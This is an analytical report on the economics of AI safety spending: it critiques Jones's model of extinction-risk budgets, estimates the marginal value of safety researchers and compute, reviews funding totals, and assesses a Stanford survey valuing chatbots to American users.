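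The comparison shows that people will give up a lot of income when they fear for their lives, but it gives much weaker support for a budget of 15.8%. Covid was short, as Jones points out, and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. At the Covid rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year if spread over a decade (own arithmetic). Jones's baseline budget adds up to 158% of one year's GDP.

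The 4% is what Americans gave up to prevent some Covid deaths, not the total value of avoiding the pandemic. In earlier work, Jones and two colleagues used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% and estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, her comment on the paper, points out that a country which lowers the risk of extinction can't keep the benefit to itself. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Lashkari adds that Covid deaths and the costs of preventing them were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would be spent on.

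Chevalier prefers asteroids as a benchmark because an asteroid could also kill everyone. By her rough calculation, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024. She rounds the cost up to $3 billion and guesses that the effort halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that would cut the risk to each of 340 million Americans by 1.2 in 100,000, which implies a price of about $0.75 million per life, compared with the $7.5 million Jones uses.

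The tenfold gap is only weak evidence that people value their lives less when everyone would die together. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and she suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge. Her calculation also assumes constant returns to spending, and the implied price would be higher if returns diminished. The gap does show that governments don't set budgets for extinction risks by multiplying lives by the VSL, and Jones's recommendation would require them to do so.

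### Which risk to put in

Jones's baseline of 1% is lower than many experts' estimates. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. The questions did not ask specifically about the next ten years, so these figures can't directly replace the 1%. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century, which Shulman and Thornley used, is about 1.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly (own arithmetic), which is almost the same as Jones's baseline.

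People disagree about how much weight the survey deserves. Lashkari says such answers can be wrong because people tend to pull small probabilities towards the middle, overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and respond to the wording of a question. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Individual experts' estimates also differ enormously. Chevalier puts the yearly chance that an asteroid causes a possible collapse of civilisation at about 1 in 700,000, and notes that asteroid probabilities like this fall within the range that individual experts have given for extinction by AI.

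The inputs have changed little since the first draft. In August 2025 slides, Jones cited a median expert estimate of 5% and kept the 1% baseline. In January 2026, he still argued that even a 1% probability justifies "economically large" action, and Gilson reported that Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

Lashkari also asks how people should decide when they don't trust any single probability. One approach is to prepare for the worst estimate that still seems credible, which would raise the budget. But people will learn more about the danger over time, and a model in which they choose only once can't show the value of adjusting the budget later.

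### Ten years of spending against one year of cost

Even if one accepts every input, the baseline budget costs more than twice what the risk reduction is worth. (The calculations from here to the end of the section are this report's own, based on the March 2025 draft.) Spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 a person, and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At a VSL of $10 million, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000, or about $23,000 with Jones's own adjustments for age and discounting.

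The probable cause is a mismatch of units. A footnote in the draft treats one year's GDP as 1/T of a period's GDP, so people who spend 15.8% for the whole period buy ten years' worth of risk reduction, which is why ξ is multiplied by ten in the formula. But the value of life is 180 years of consumption, and Jones compares it with the utility of consumption in a single unit of time. If that unit is the ten-year period, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption, not 180. The draft therefore seems to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of forgone consumption when it calculates the cost.

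Jones handles this differently in his introduction. A person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and he spreads that sum over the 10 to 20 years before the danger, which comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. That would cover avoiding the whole 1%, whereas people in the model pay 15.8% a year to avoid a third of it. The woman in the previous section, who had the same curvature and value of life, would have given up at most 15% a year for ten years to remove the entire risk.

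The condition for a zero budget looks odd for the same reason. If spending a year's GDP on safety removes a share ξ of the mitigable risk, and removing all of it is worth WTP, then that spending buys safety worth about ξ × WTP. Continued spending until 2036 does not make a dollar spent in 2027 buy ten times as much, so the condition should not multiply the return by *T*.

Later versions do not settle whether the units are an error. The August 2025 slides contain the same calibration and results. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the chapter published by the University of Chicago Press, repeats the headline conclusions in its abstract, with no sign of a change in units. Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari raises the point. It is therefore not an established error, and Jones may have an unstated reason for the units.

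### A check from computer security

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's standard result on how much a firm should spend to protect its computers offers a way to test the budget without relying on Jones's calibration of effectiveness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) has a section on applying their approach to controls on AI agents.

The version needed here is easy to derive. Suppose removing all of the mitigable risk is worth *L* dollars, and spending *z* dollars removes a share 1 − exp(−az) of it. Suppose also that every dollar given up hurts equally. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety:

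a × L × exp(−az) = 1, so z = ln(aL) ÷ a

Call the return on the first dollar *k*, which equals *aL*. Total spending as a share of the mitigable loss is then

z ÷ L = ln(k) ÷ k

If *k* is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. At *k* = 2 it is 35% of the mitigable loss, and at *k* = 10 it is only 23%, because very effective spending soon leaves little risk to remove. The best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the mitigable loss, and it reaches that share at *k* = e.

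In Jones's baseline, the mitigable loss is 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000 a person. Total spending should therefore be at most about $18,400, which is 3.3% of consumption a year for ten years. With his adjustments for age and discounting, the limit falls to about $12,600, or 2.2% a year. His $88,000 is about five times the higher limit and seven times the lower one. The curvature of utility can't explain the difference, because it makes each additional dollar spent reduce utility by more, which lowers the best budget.

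At a 1% risk, even a safety budget of 2.2% of GDP would be hard to justify. Spending a full year's GDP would have to remove about 99% of the mitigable risk, whereas Jones assumes it would remove 50%.

### The budget recomputed

Counting all ten years of forgone consumption as a cost divides the right-hand side of the baseline equation by ten, so its constant falls from 4.23 to 0.42. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%.

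| Risk without mitigation | Best budget by the draft's formula | With all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The same numbers reappear further down the last column because multiplying the cost by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and uses the tenfold cost would therefore get the same budget that Jones recommends for a risk of 1%.

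The change affects nearly all of his results. The 11 cases in his table that ignore future generations all drop to zero, although the one with highly effective spending barely does. The case with modest altruism falls from 29.5% to about 4.9%. In the random simulations, a rough numerical integration gives a budget of zero in about 85% of runs, or about half if the risk can be as high as 10%. The back-of-the-envelope figure falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18%.

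These zeros are no more robust than the large budgets they replace, because they depend just as much on the exponential curve. The curve has only one parameter for effectiveness, so the assumed effect of spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, also determines the return on the first billion dollars. If $31 trillion removes half of the mitigable risk, the first $100 billion removes about 0.2% of it, or 0.0011 percentage points of a 1% risk. If the lives of 330 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, that reduction is worth about $37 billion, less than the $100 billion spent.

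Yet nobody knows what $31 trillion of safety spending would do, so it is an odd starting point for estimating the value of the first $100 billion. The cheapest and most promising projects would normally come first. A budget of $100 billion, which Jones calls "straightforward to justify" in his August slides, would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, only about three times the reduction the curve implies.

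Actual spending is far below any of these amounts. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide in 2024. An extra $100 million would pay for itself, counting American lives alone, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 3 in 100 million.

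## The return on the next dollar of safety research

Whether another $100 million of research would lower the risk of extinction by 3 in 100 million depends on what that particular money buys. The value of one more researcher is the product of three numbers:

value = stake × mitigable risk × share of the mitigable risk that one more researcher removes

The first is the same for every project, so a donor can't use it to decide which projects to fund or when to stop. The second is the chance that research could change the outcome at all. The last is mostly guesswork, and it may be zero or negative.

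### Average and marginal researchers

Suppose that 8 billion lives are at stake and that *n* researchers avert a disaster with probability

10% × (1 − exp(−n/500))

The numbers in this example are own arithmetic.

| Researchers | Risk removed (percentage points) | Average per researcher | Added by the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.0181 | 0.0164 |
| 500 | 6.32 | 0.0126 | 0.0074 |
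| 1,000 | 8.65 | 0.0086 | 0.0027 |
| 2,000 | 9.82 | 0.0049 | 0.0004 |

In a field of 1,000 safety researchers, the average researcher saves about 690,000 lives in expectation, and the next one to join saves about 217,000. Using the average overstates the next researcher's value more than threefold, though she should probably still take the job. In a field of 5,000, with the same stake, the average is still 160,000 lives, but the next researcher saves only 73.

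A 2022 estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum made this mistake. Its author gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where safety work matters, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would. On the curve above, 500 people achieve 73% as much as 1,000.

The author then added a correction based on how much the field would achieve if it were half as large. If the curve is exponential, that estimate is enough to calculate how much the next researcher adds compared with the average one. The next researcher adds 65% as much if half the field would achieve 60% of the total, 18% as much if it would achieve 80%, and only 5% as much if it would achieve 90% (own arithmetic). Another commenter doubted that anyone could determine the curve's shape, which may include stretches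 where each new researcher adds more than the last.

*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has the same problem. Its middle estimate is based on an assumed 50% chance that five years of research would lower the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, which would save 12.5 billion years of life on average. Divided among 2,500 researchers, that is a million years of life for each year a researcher works, or about one life every five minutes. The low estimate is one life per year of work.

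When a commenter asked whether much of this research has anything to do with extinction, the author suggested adjusting the headcount, for example to 200 if only 200 people do anything worthwhile. But the author assumes the field's total effect in advance and divides it by the headcount, so this change would make each of the 200 look 12.5 times as valuable. The calculation can't show that the field is less useful than the author thought.

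### What a career is worth

Hazem, a first-year university student, wrote *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) to compare a career in AI safety with starting a company and giving the profits to charity. He assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5%, rather than dividing by headcount. The 5% is the bottom of a range that a commenter had suggested for the 2022 estimate. On this assumption, 1% more effort lowers the risk by about 0.074% (own arithmetic), seven times the response that Jones considers a plausible minimum.

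| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Cut in the risk per doubling of effort | 5% |
| Effort of the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years |
| His own effort, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Part of it that would not happen without him | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through a charity | $4,000 |

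His career is short because he expects it to end when AI can do the job, around 2033. He concludes that the career would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities. He raises this to $18.4 million because a child whom a charity saves now might die in an AI catastrophe, or might have survived anyway if AI ended poverty. Over 3.6 working years, that is $5.1 million a year.

The inputs in the post do not reproduce these results. Multiplying them gives about 1,700 lives, or $6.8 million, which is half his total (own arithmetic). He also reports that lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% cuts the yearly figure to $1 million, but a proportional cut would give about $3 million. His spreadsheet may contain steps the post does not describe.

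In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out a larger error. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% risk to the group, whose 2022 estimate was actually 25%. He no longer knew where his figure came from, but thought he had probably failed to check it while using the AI system Claude to find sources. He had also cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that doesn't exist. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

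The correction favours safety work, since a risk of 25% would raise the result to at least $170 million a year (own arithmetic). The member who found the mistake thought the original inputs were still a conservative estimate. That is reasonable for the risk, but not for the effect of a doubling, for which Hazem says he has no empirical basis. He advises people to act on such comparisons only if one career looks at least five times better than another. Even that threshold seems too low, given that one wrong citation changed the answer 33-fold.

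His comparison is also with donations to global health, but a donor who already cares about AI could pay for safety research directly. If $200,000 a year were enough to hire an equally good researcher who would otherwise do something else, giving that sum would do as much good as becoming a researcher. The $5.1 million would then be an estimate of what $200,000 of safety funding achieves.

### Is safety underfunded a thousandfold?

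*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more on AI safety ("3 OOMs" is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000). The pseudonymous author takes 1% to 8% of GDP from Jones, converts it to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, and divides by the little over $100 million that the world spent in 2024. The upper figure is too low, since $1.5 trillion is about 5% of American GDP, not 8%.

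The 2024 figure is out of date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives estimates for the main donors:

| Donor | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Smaller donors | 29 | 50 |
| Total (own arithmetic) | 554 | 1,780 |

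The 2026 figures are especially rough. Longview's, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. But even allowing for double counting, donors will probably spend over ten times the amount the claim is based on in 2026. At 1% of GDP, or about $310 billion, Jones's budget is around 170 times the 2026 total, and at 8% it is 1,400 times (own arithmetic). The thousandfold gap therefore holds only near the top of his range.

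Governments and AI laboratories spend money on safety too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and that by Anthropic's own estimate about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If research takes between half and three quarters of the total, Anthropic's safety compute costs roughly $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year (own arithmetic), more than all the donors in the table gave in 2025. This figure is very rough, because the 6% comes from a single week and from labels that staff applied as best they could.

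For other laboratories, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collects the titles of the laboratories' published research and uses a language model to judge which concern safety. This measures publications, not money, and the paper warns that DeepMind is hard to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic because a paper in an index is not the same as a post on a company's front page.

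The return on the next dollar depends on the curve that links spending to risk, so even a correct ratio between the best budget and the actual one is not enough to calculate it. People who agree on everything else can choose curves that give returns thousands of times apart. With a 1% risk and the same value for American lives as before, the first dollar buys about 37 cents' worth of safety on Jones's exponential curve. If instead every doubling of spending lowers the risk by 5%, starting from 2026's $1.8 billion, the next dollar buys about $1,400 worth (own arithmetic).

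The best budget differs just as much between the curves. It is zero on the exponential curve and about $1.5 trillion on the doubling curve, which is over 800 times the 2026 total (this report's own arithmetic, which ignores that giving up consumption hurts more as spending grows). The claim of a thousandfold shortfall could therefore be right, but it would require the 5% rule to hold for almost ten doublings in a row, and nobody has shown that it holds for even one doubling.

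There is also a practical limit to how fast the field could grow. One per cent of American GDP, or $310 billion, is more than all private AI investment in the United States in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a recent Canadian programme that supports four alignment projects at up to $165,000 a year each. It would take well over a million such projects to use up $310 billion. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports one safety research group's funding commitments for 2025, and $310 billion would fund about 10,000 groups on that scale. Most of these projects and organisations do not exist. The next $100 million could still be an excellent investment, because it would only need to fund the best work available now.

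### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A laboratory can expand safety research without new money by moving compute it already owns from either serving customers or capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. Gan compares these two options.

His scenario begins when AI can take over programmers' work and ends 18 months later, when it outperforms the top human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control during this period. At the start, capability research uses 50% of the laboratory's compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. If these shares never change, the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

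The danger in any month is

[*h* + *k* × speed of progress] × exp(−S)

Here *h* is the monthly risk of living with models at the current level of capability, and *k* is the risk of each step to a higher level. Both can change as models improve. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. If safety research gets a share *s* of compute, that stock grows in proportion to

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

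The first half is what researchers learn without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns to compute. Raising the share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about 21%, while raising it from 10% to 15% adds only 16 percentage points (own arithmetic).

Gan measures the loss to customers in services, not dollars. He assumes that the value of these services rises with the square root of compute, so the last unit of compute customers receive is worth half as much to them as the average unit. If their share of compute falls from 45% to *i* for the whole period, they lose a fraction 1 − √(i ÷ 45%) of the value. His main case allows a loss of 11.5%, or about two months' worth of services. This lowers the customers' share to 35.2% and raises the safety share to 14.8%. Safety knowledge then grows 36% faster (own arithmetic),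 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

The same sacrifice achieves more if the laboratory makes most of it early, because early knowledge protects people for longer and customers lose less while compute is scarce and the models are still weak. In the best schedule Gan finds, safety research's share of compute starts at over a third and returns to 5% once capability is halfway to its final level. This schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%.

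The 24-point cut in risk from tripling safety compute depends on judgments and assumptions, so it is not an established effect. The 75% and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that a more cautious regime would lower the risk to 40%. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses a productivity of safety research that matches the 40%, but no one has measured that productivity. He also assumes the compute shares and how far models improve.

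The same schedule lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%, and one of 5% to 2.6%, removing a little under half of the cumulative danger in each case. The assumption that the danger ends with the 18 months matters much more than the starting risk. In one variant where the danger continues, keeping the safety share at 14.8% leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

### When capability research should pay

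Moving compute from capability research to safety research slows AI progress. Researchers then have more time to learn before each dangerous level of capability, but people also spend longer exposed to the danger at each level. Under Gan's assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

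Customers still lose something, because they get better models later. They also wait longer for the compute that capability research will free up when it ends, which is a large loss if they can use that compute and a small one if they can't. The table shows the next unit of safety compute in each case, after customers have given up enough to raise the safety share to 14.8%.

| Source of the compute | Danger removed | Services lost | Danger removed per unit of services |
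|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The funding threshold is the share of compute customers would receive, once capability research has finished, at which customers and capability research are equally good sources of safety compute. Gan puts it at 63.5%. The next unit of safety compute should come from customers if their share would be above that, and from capability research if it would be below.

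The threshold rises with the amount that customers have already given up, because each further cut hurts them more. Once customers have lost about 30% of the value of their services, capability research becomes the better source even if customers could use all of the freed compute. The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra compute to customers declines. With a fourth root in place of the square root, the threshold rises to 240%, so capability research should always be the source. With an exponent of three quarters, the threshold is 43%, and customers should be the source even if they could use none of the freed compute. Gan chose the square root and did not estimate it from data.

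Further safety work should also take compute from capability research, however much customers can use, if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because slowing it a little then causes less delay. Gan finds that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. He infers that the company should slow its capability research to free compute for further safety work. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, as he acknowledges, and the research share could be below 64%.

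### Shortages of people and access

Money buys little research if the field lacks people who can do it well. Hazem cites a count of about 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical work. Donors gave about $500,000 for each of them that year (own arithmetic), and will give around $1.3 million each in 2026 if the field has grown by a fifth since then. Money therefore seems to be getting less scarce relative to people, though some of it pays for compute or for work in later years.

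The field does not seem to be short of applicants. Hazem quotes figures from MATS, a large training programme, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year but the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. The field may instead lack experienced people to supervise new researchers, or organisations to employ them. If so, a new research manager could be worth far more than another graduate because she could help several graduates become useful, a difference that averages for the whole field do not show.

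Researchers also need access to the models they study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a researcher named Krueger says many people believe they must join a company to work on the most advanced models. According to the article, access also varies within the companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. A grant to an outside team is worth less if the team can't use the relevant model, and the best use of the money may be to arrange access for existing teams.

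How far compute can make up for a lack of people depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose both contribute equally to research and a laboratory increases compute tenfold without hiring anyone. Research output rises 1.8-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 3.2-fold if it is 1 and 4.3-fold if it is 2 (own arithmetic, assuming constant elasticity). At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited compute could at most double output, because the fixed number of people would limit it.

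Gan does not model researchers separately, but his assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute has a similar effect. If nine tenths needed none, raising the safety share to 14.8% would speed up learning by 7% rather than 36% (own arithmetic). Slowing capability research would then make more sense, because it gives people time to learn even without more chips.

### Safety work that makes AI more powerful

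Some safety research also makes AI more useful. A company can't sell a household robot that occasionally injures children, so research that prevents the injuries lets it sell the robot sooner. If the same research does nothing about rarer and worse failures, it may increase the total risk. Michael Dickens raises this objection in a comment on Hazem's post. He believes that much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise, and he would advise against a career in the field for anyone who can't explain how this happened and how to avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, goes further and says the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive.

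Hazem replied with a possible correction, which uses a 90% chance that each doubling of effort lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is then 8%, so the objection reduces the benefit by only a fifth. At even odds, the expected benefit would be zero, however large the stake. Another commenter pointed to the default settings for a small alignment project in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. With these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect has a 70% chance of being good. That gives about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm (own arithmetic). A donor could learn more by finding out whether a particular project is likely to help or do harm than by refining an estimate of the stake.

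Gan's results suggest that such spillovers matter more than most other uncertainties about safety research. He considers a regulator who must fix the compute shares before knowing how safety research works, and tries 13 possibilities for how it works. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. With spillovers, it can add 5.9 percentage points, even in the main case where customers can use all the freed compute.

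Gan argues that safety work costs customers less when it also advances capability, so a regulator who knew this could require more of it. Gan counts the earlier arrival of new capabilities as a saving for customers, whereas Dickens sees it mainly as a loss of time to prepare. Both effects can be real, and a project's net value depends on whether the knowledge it produces outweighs the preparation time it takes away.

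### When AI does the research

If AI systems could do the work of safety researchers, a laboratory could expand its research by buying more compute, and the shortage of people would matter less. The return on spending would rise until something else limited progress, most likely checking the results.

Two of the works above give limited evidence on this. Gan used Claude to derive and check his algebra, write his simulations and edit his draft, and says he checked all the output himself. Hazem used it for calculations and to find sources, and the false risk figure stayed in his post for almost six weeks until a member of Samotsvety, one of the few people who knew the right number, happened to notice it. Neither measured how much time he saved, and neither was doing technical alignment work, but in both cases a person still had to check the results.

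Automation also affects when a laboratory should do safety research. If AI will soon make that research much more productive, the laboratory might do better to wait and use its compute to serve customers in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive over the 18 months, while safety research becomes no more productive. When he lets the productivity of safety research triple as well, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should still be higher at the start than at the end. Waiting could be better only if the productivity of safety research rose to at least 3.16 times its initial level, because less danger remains to be prevented when discoveries come late.

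## What users say AI is worth to them

Gan measured the services customers lose to safety research but didn't put a dollar value on them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates the dollar value of chatbots from its survey about giving them up for a month. It estimates that in early 2026 they were worth $172 billion a year to American users, beyond what those users paid.

### From one question to a national total

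The researchers recruited users of generative AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the US census by age, gender and ethnicity. They analysed answers from 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person answered one yes-or-no question about money, which asked whether they would give up AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a given amount. The researchers picked the amount at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

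A person who says yes to $50 reveals only that her willingness to accept (WTA) is $50 or less. But because chance decides who sees which offer, the seven groups are comparable, and the share of each group that says no gives one point on a demand curve. The researchers draw a smooth curve through these points, which can be written as

share who keep access at price *p* = 1 ÷ [1 + (*p* ÷ *m*)^*b*]

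Here *m* is the median, the payment at which half of users would give up access, and *b* determines how quickly the share who accept grows as the offer rises. The published results for March 2026 imply a *b* of about 0.41. On that curve, 73% of users would turn down $1, 51% would turn down $10 and 29% would turn down $100 (own arithmetic).

The mean is the area under the curve. A user who needs $300 to give up access would keep it at any lower price, so she adds $300 to the area. The researchers measure the area only up to $500, their highest offer, then multiply the mean by 12 months and by the number of users.

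| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 | 205.8 million | 206.3 million |
| Share who use generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Mean × 12 × users | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |
| Median × 12 × users (own arithmetic) | $4.0 billion | $15.9 billion |

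The study's text rounds the 2026 median to $11.40 and in places gives $2.27 for 2025. Its user count is probably too low because it leaves out everyone over 64.

Part of the almost 50% increase between the two surveys arises because the July 2025 total uses a 48% usage rate from early 2025. The same source gives 55% for August, which would raise the July 2025 total to $133 billion and reduce the increase to 29% (own arithmetic). A third survey, in July 2026, puts the total at $183 billion. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

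### Mean or median

Multiplying the median by the number of users gives about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the headline figure. But the mean is the right statistic for a total. Suppose nine users would each give up chatbots for $5, and a tenth user, who runs her business with them, would need $500. Compensating all ten would cost $545, which is ten times the mean of $54.50, whereas ten times the median is only $50.

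The gap between the mean and the median is normal for a product that a few people rely on and most could do without, so it doesn't necessarily show that something is wrong with the estimate. *What AI is actually worth*, by the pseudonymous blogger stevenc81, treats it as the first sign of a problem. The mean does, however, depend mostly on the part of the curve that the survey measures worst. About 270 people saw each offer, and the study reports that 12% refused $500, which would be around 33 people. Nearly half of the mean comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the survey asked about only the two end points. The curve that reproduces the published median and mean has 17.5% of users refusing $500. If the true share is 12%, the mean is somewhat too high (all calculations are this report's own).

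The mean also depends on where the researchers stop counting. The table applies other caps to the same curve.

| Highest value counted | Mean WTA per month | National total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the study's choice) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

The alternative figures are this report's own calculations. The researchers call their $500 cap conservative because some users would demand more, and a higher cap could only raise the total. But when *b* is below 1, the area under this curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so the fitted mean would be infinite without a cap. The $172 billion therefore depends a good deal on the choice of $500 as the top offer. It would help more to ask the people who refused $500 how much they would need than to survey more people at the lower prices.

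### What respondents were giving up

The study describes its question as covering "all AI tools", but the questionnaire's wording is "any AI tool", which some respondents may have taken to mean just one product. The difference matters because chatbots are substitutes. The average respondent uses 2.6 of them, and someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini the same day. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied American card payments and found that consumers increasingly treat the main services as close substitutes. A user may therefore lose almost nothing if one service disappears, even if she would lose a lot without any of them. Adding up the value of each product separately would give a total that is far too small.

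stevenc81 would halve the estimate because people without ChatGPT could use search engines, Wikipedia, colleagues or rival AI models. The rival models would be gone too if respondents understood the question as the researchers intended. They would keep the other alternatives during the month, so their answers should already allow for them. The researchers suspect an error in the opposite direction, since respondents may forget the AI built into search results and customer service.

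Work use is harder to deal with. Almost half of the respondents use AI for their jobs, and some of their employers pay for the subscription. An employee who loses her chatbot for a month might have to work later, which is a loss to her. She might also produce less, which is mainly a loss to her employer and may show up in GDP. The survey can't separate the two. stevenc81 would remove work use from the estimate, but that would also exclude the value of the free time she gains by using AI. In the study's statistical model, work use adds about $9 a month to the median. Anyone who adds the $172 billion to an estimate of productivity gains at work will count some of the benefit twice.

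The sample may also contain too many heavy users. In April 2026, 2.9% of American consumers paid for at least one of the four main services, according to Egan and colleagues. If 56% of adults use AI, about 5% of users pay for it (own arithmetic), whereas 25.5% of the Stanford respondents have a paid subscription. Employer plans explain part of the difference, since the card data behind the 2.9% leave them out. The 2.9% also refers to a filtered sample of 82 million people and depends on how the researchers identified purchases, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

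People who take paid online surveys are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most, and the median valuation among regular users is about $37 a month higher than among infrequent users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its respondents may be more digitally engaged than the public, but replies that it surveys only users and takes the number of users from an outside source. This keeps the survey sample from skewing the user count, but it does not correct for how heavily respondents use AI.

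### A month, a year and real money

The study multiplies a monthly value by 12, although nobody in the survey considered a year without AI. According to the study, people might demand more than 12 times as much for a year, which would make its total too low.

Experiments on Facebook give mixed evidence. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, held auctions in which people bid the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. In the first auction, 122 people on a college campus bid on deactivating for several lengths of time. After subtracting the bid for one hour, which mostly reflects the nuisance of deactivating, the mean value per day was $4.17 for one day and $5.29 for a week. The median per day fell from $2.00 to $1.89 (the per-day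 figures for a week are our calculation).

In their auctions for a full year, the mean bids were $1,139 to $2,076, but the medians were only $100 to $200. These figures exclude people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000. The median for a week in the first auction, multiplied by 52, is $676 a year, although the bidders were different people. For chatbots, people could ask for more or less than 12 times as much to give them up for a year as for a month. Someone who loses them for a month can postpone some tasks, which makes a short loss easier to bear, but over a year she has time to learn to manage without them.

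The Facebook auctions also involved real money, and most of the winners had to show that they had left Facebook. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, which valued popular digital goods with the same kind of question as the AI study, included versions designed to give participants an incentive to answer honestly. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Users Want to Be Paid a Lot to Quit* (2018) reports that the median user in that research wanted $40 to $50 to give up Facebook for a month. People can therefore place a high value on a free service even when real money is involved.

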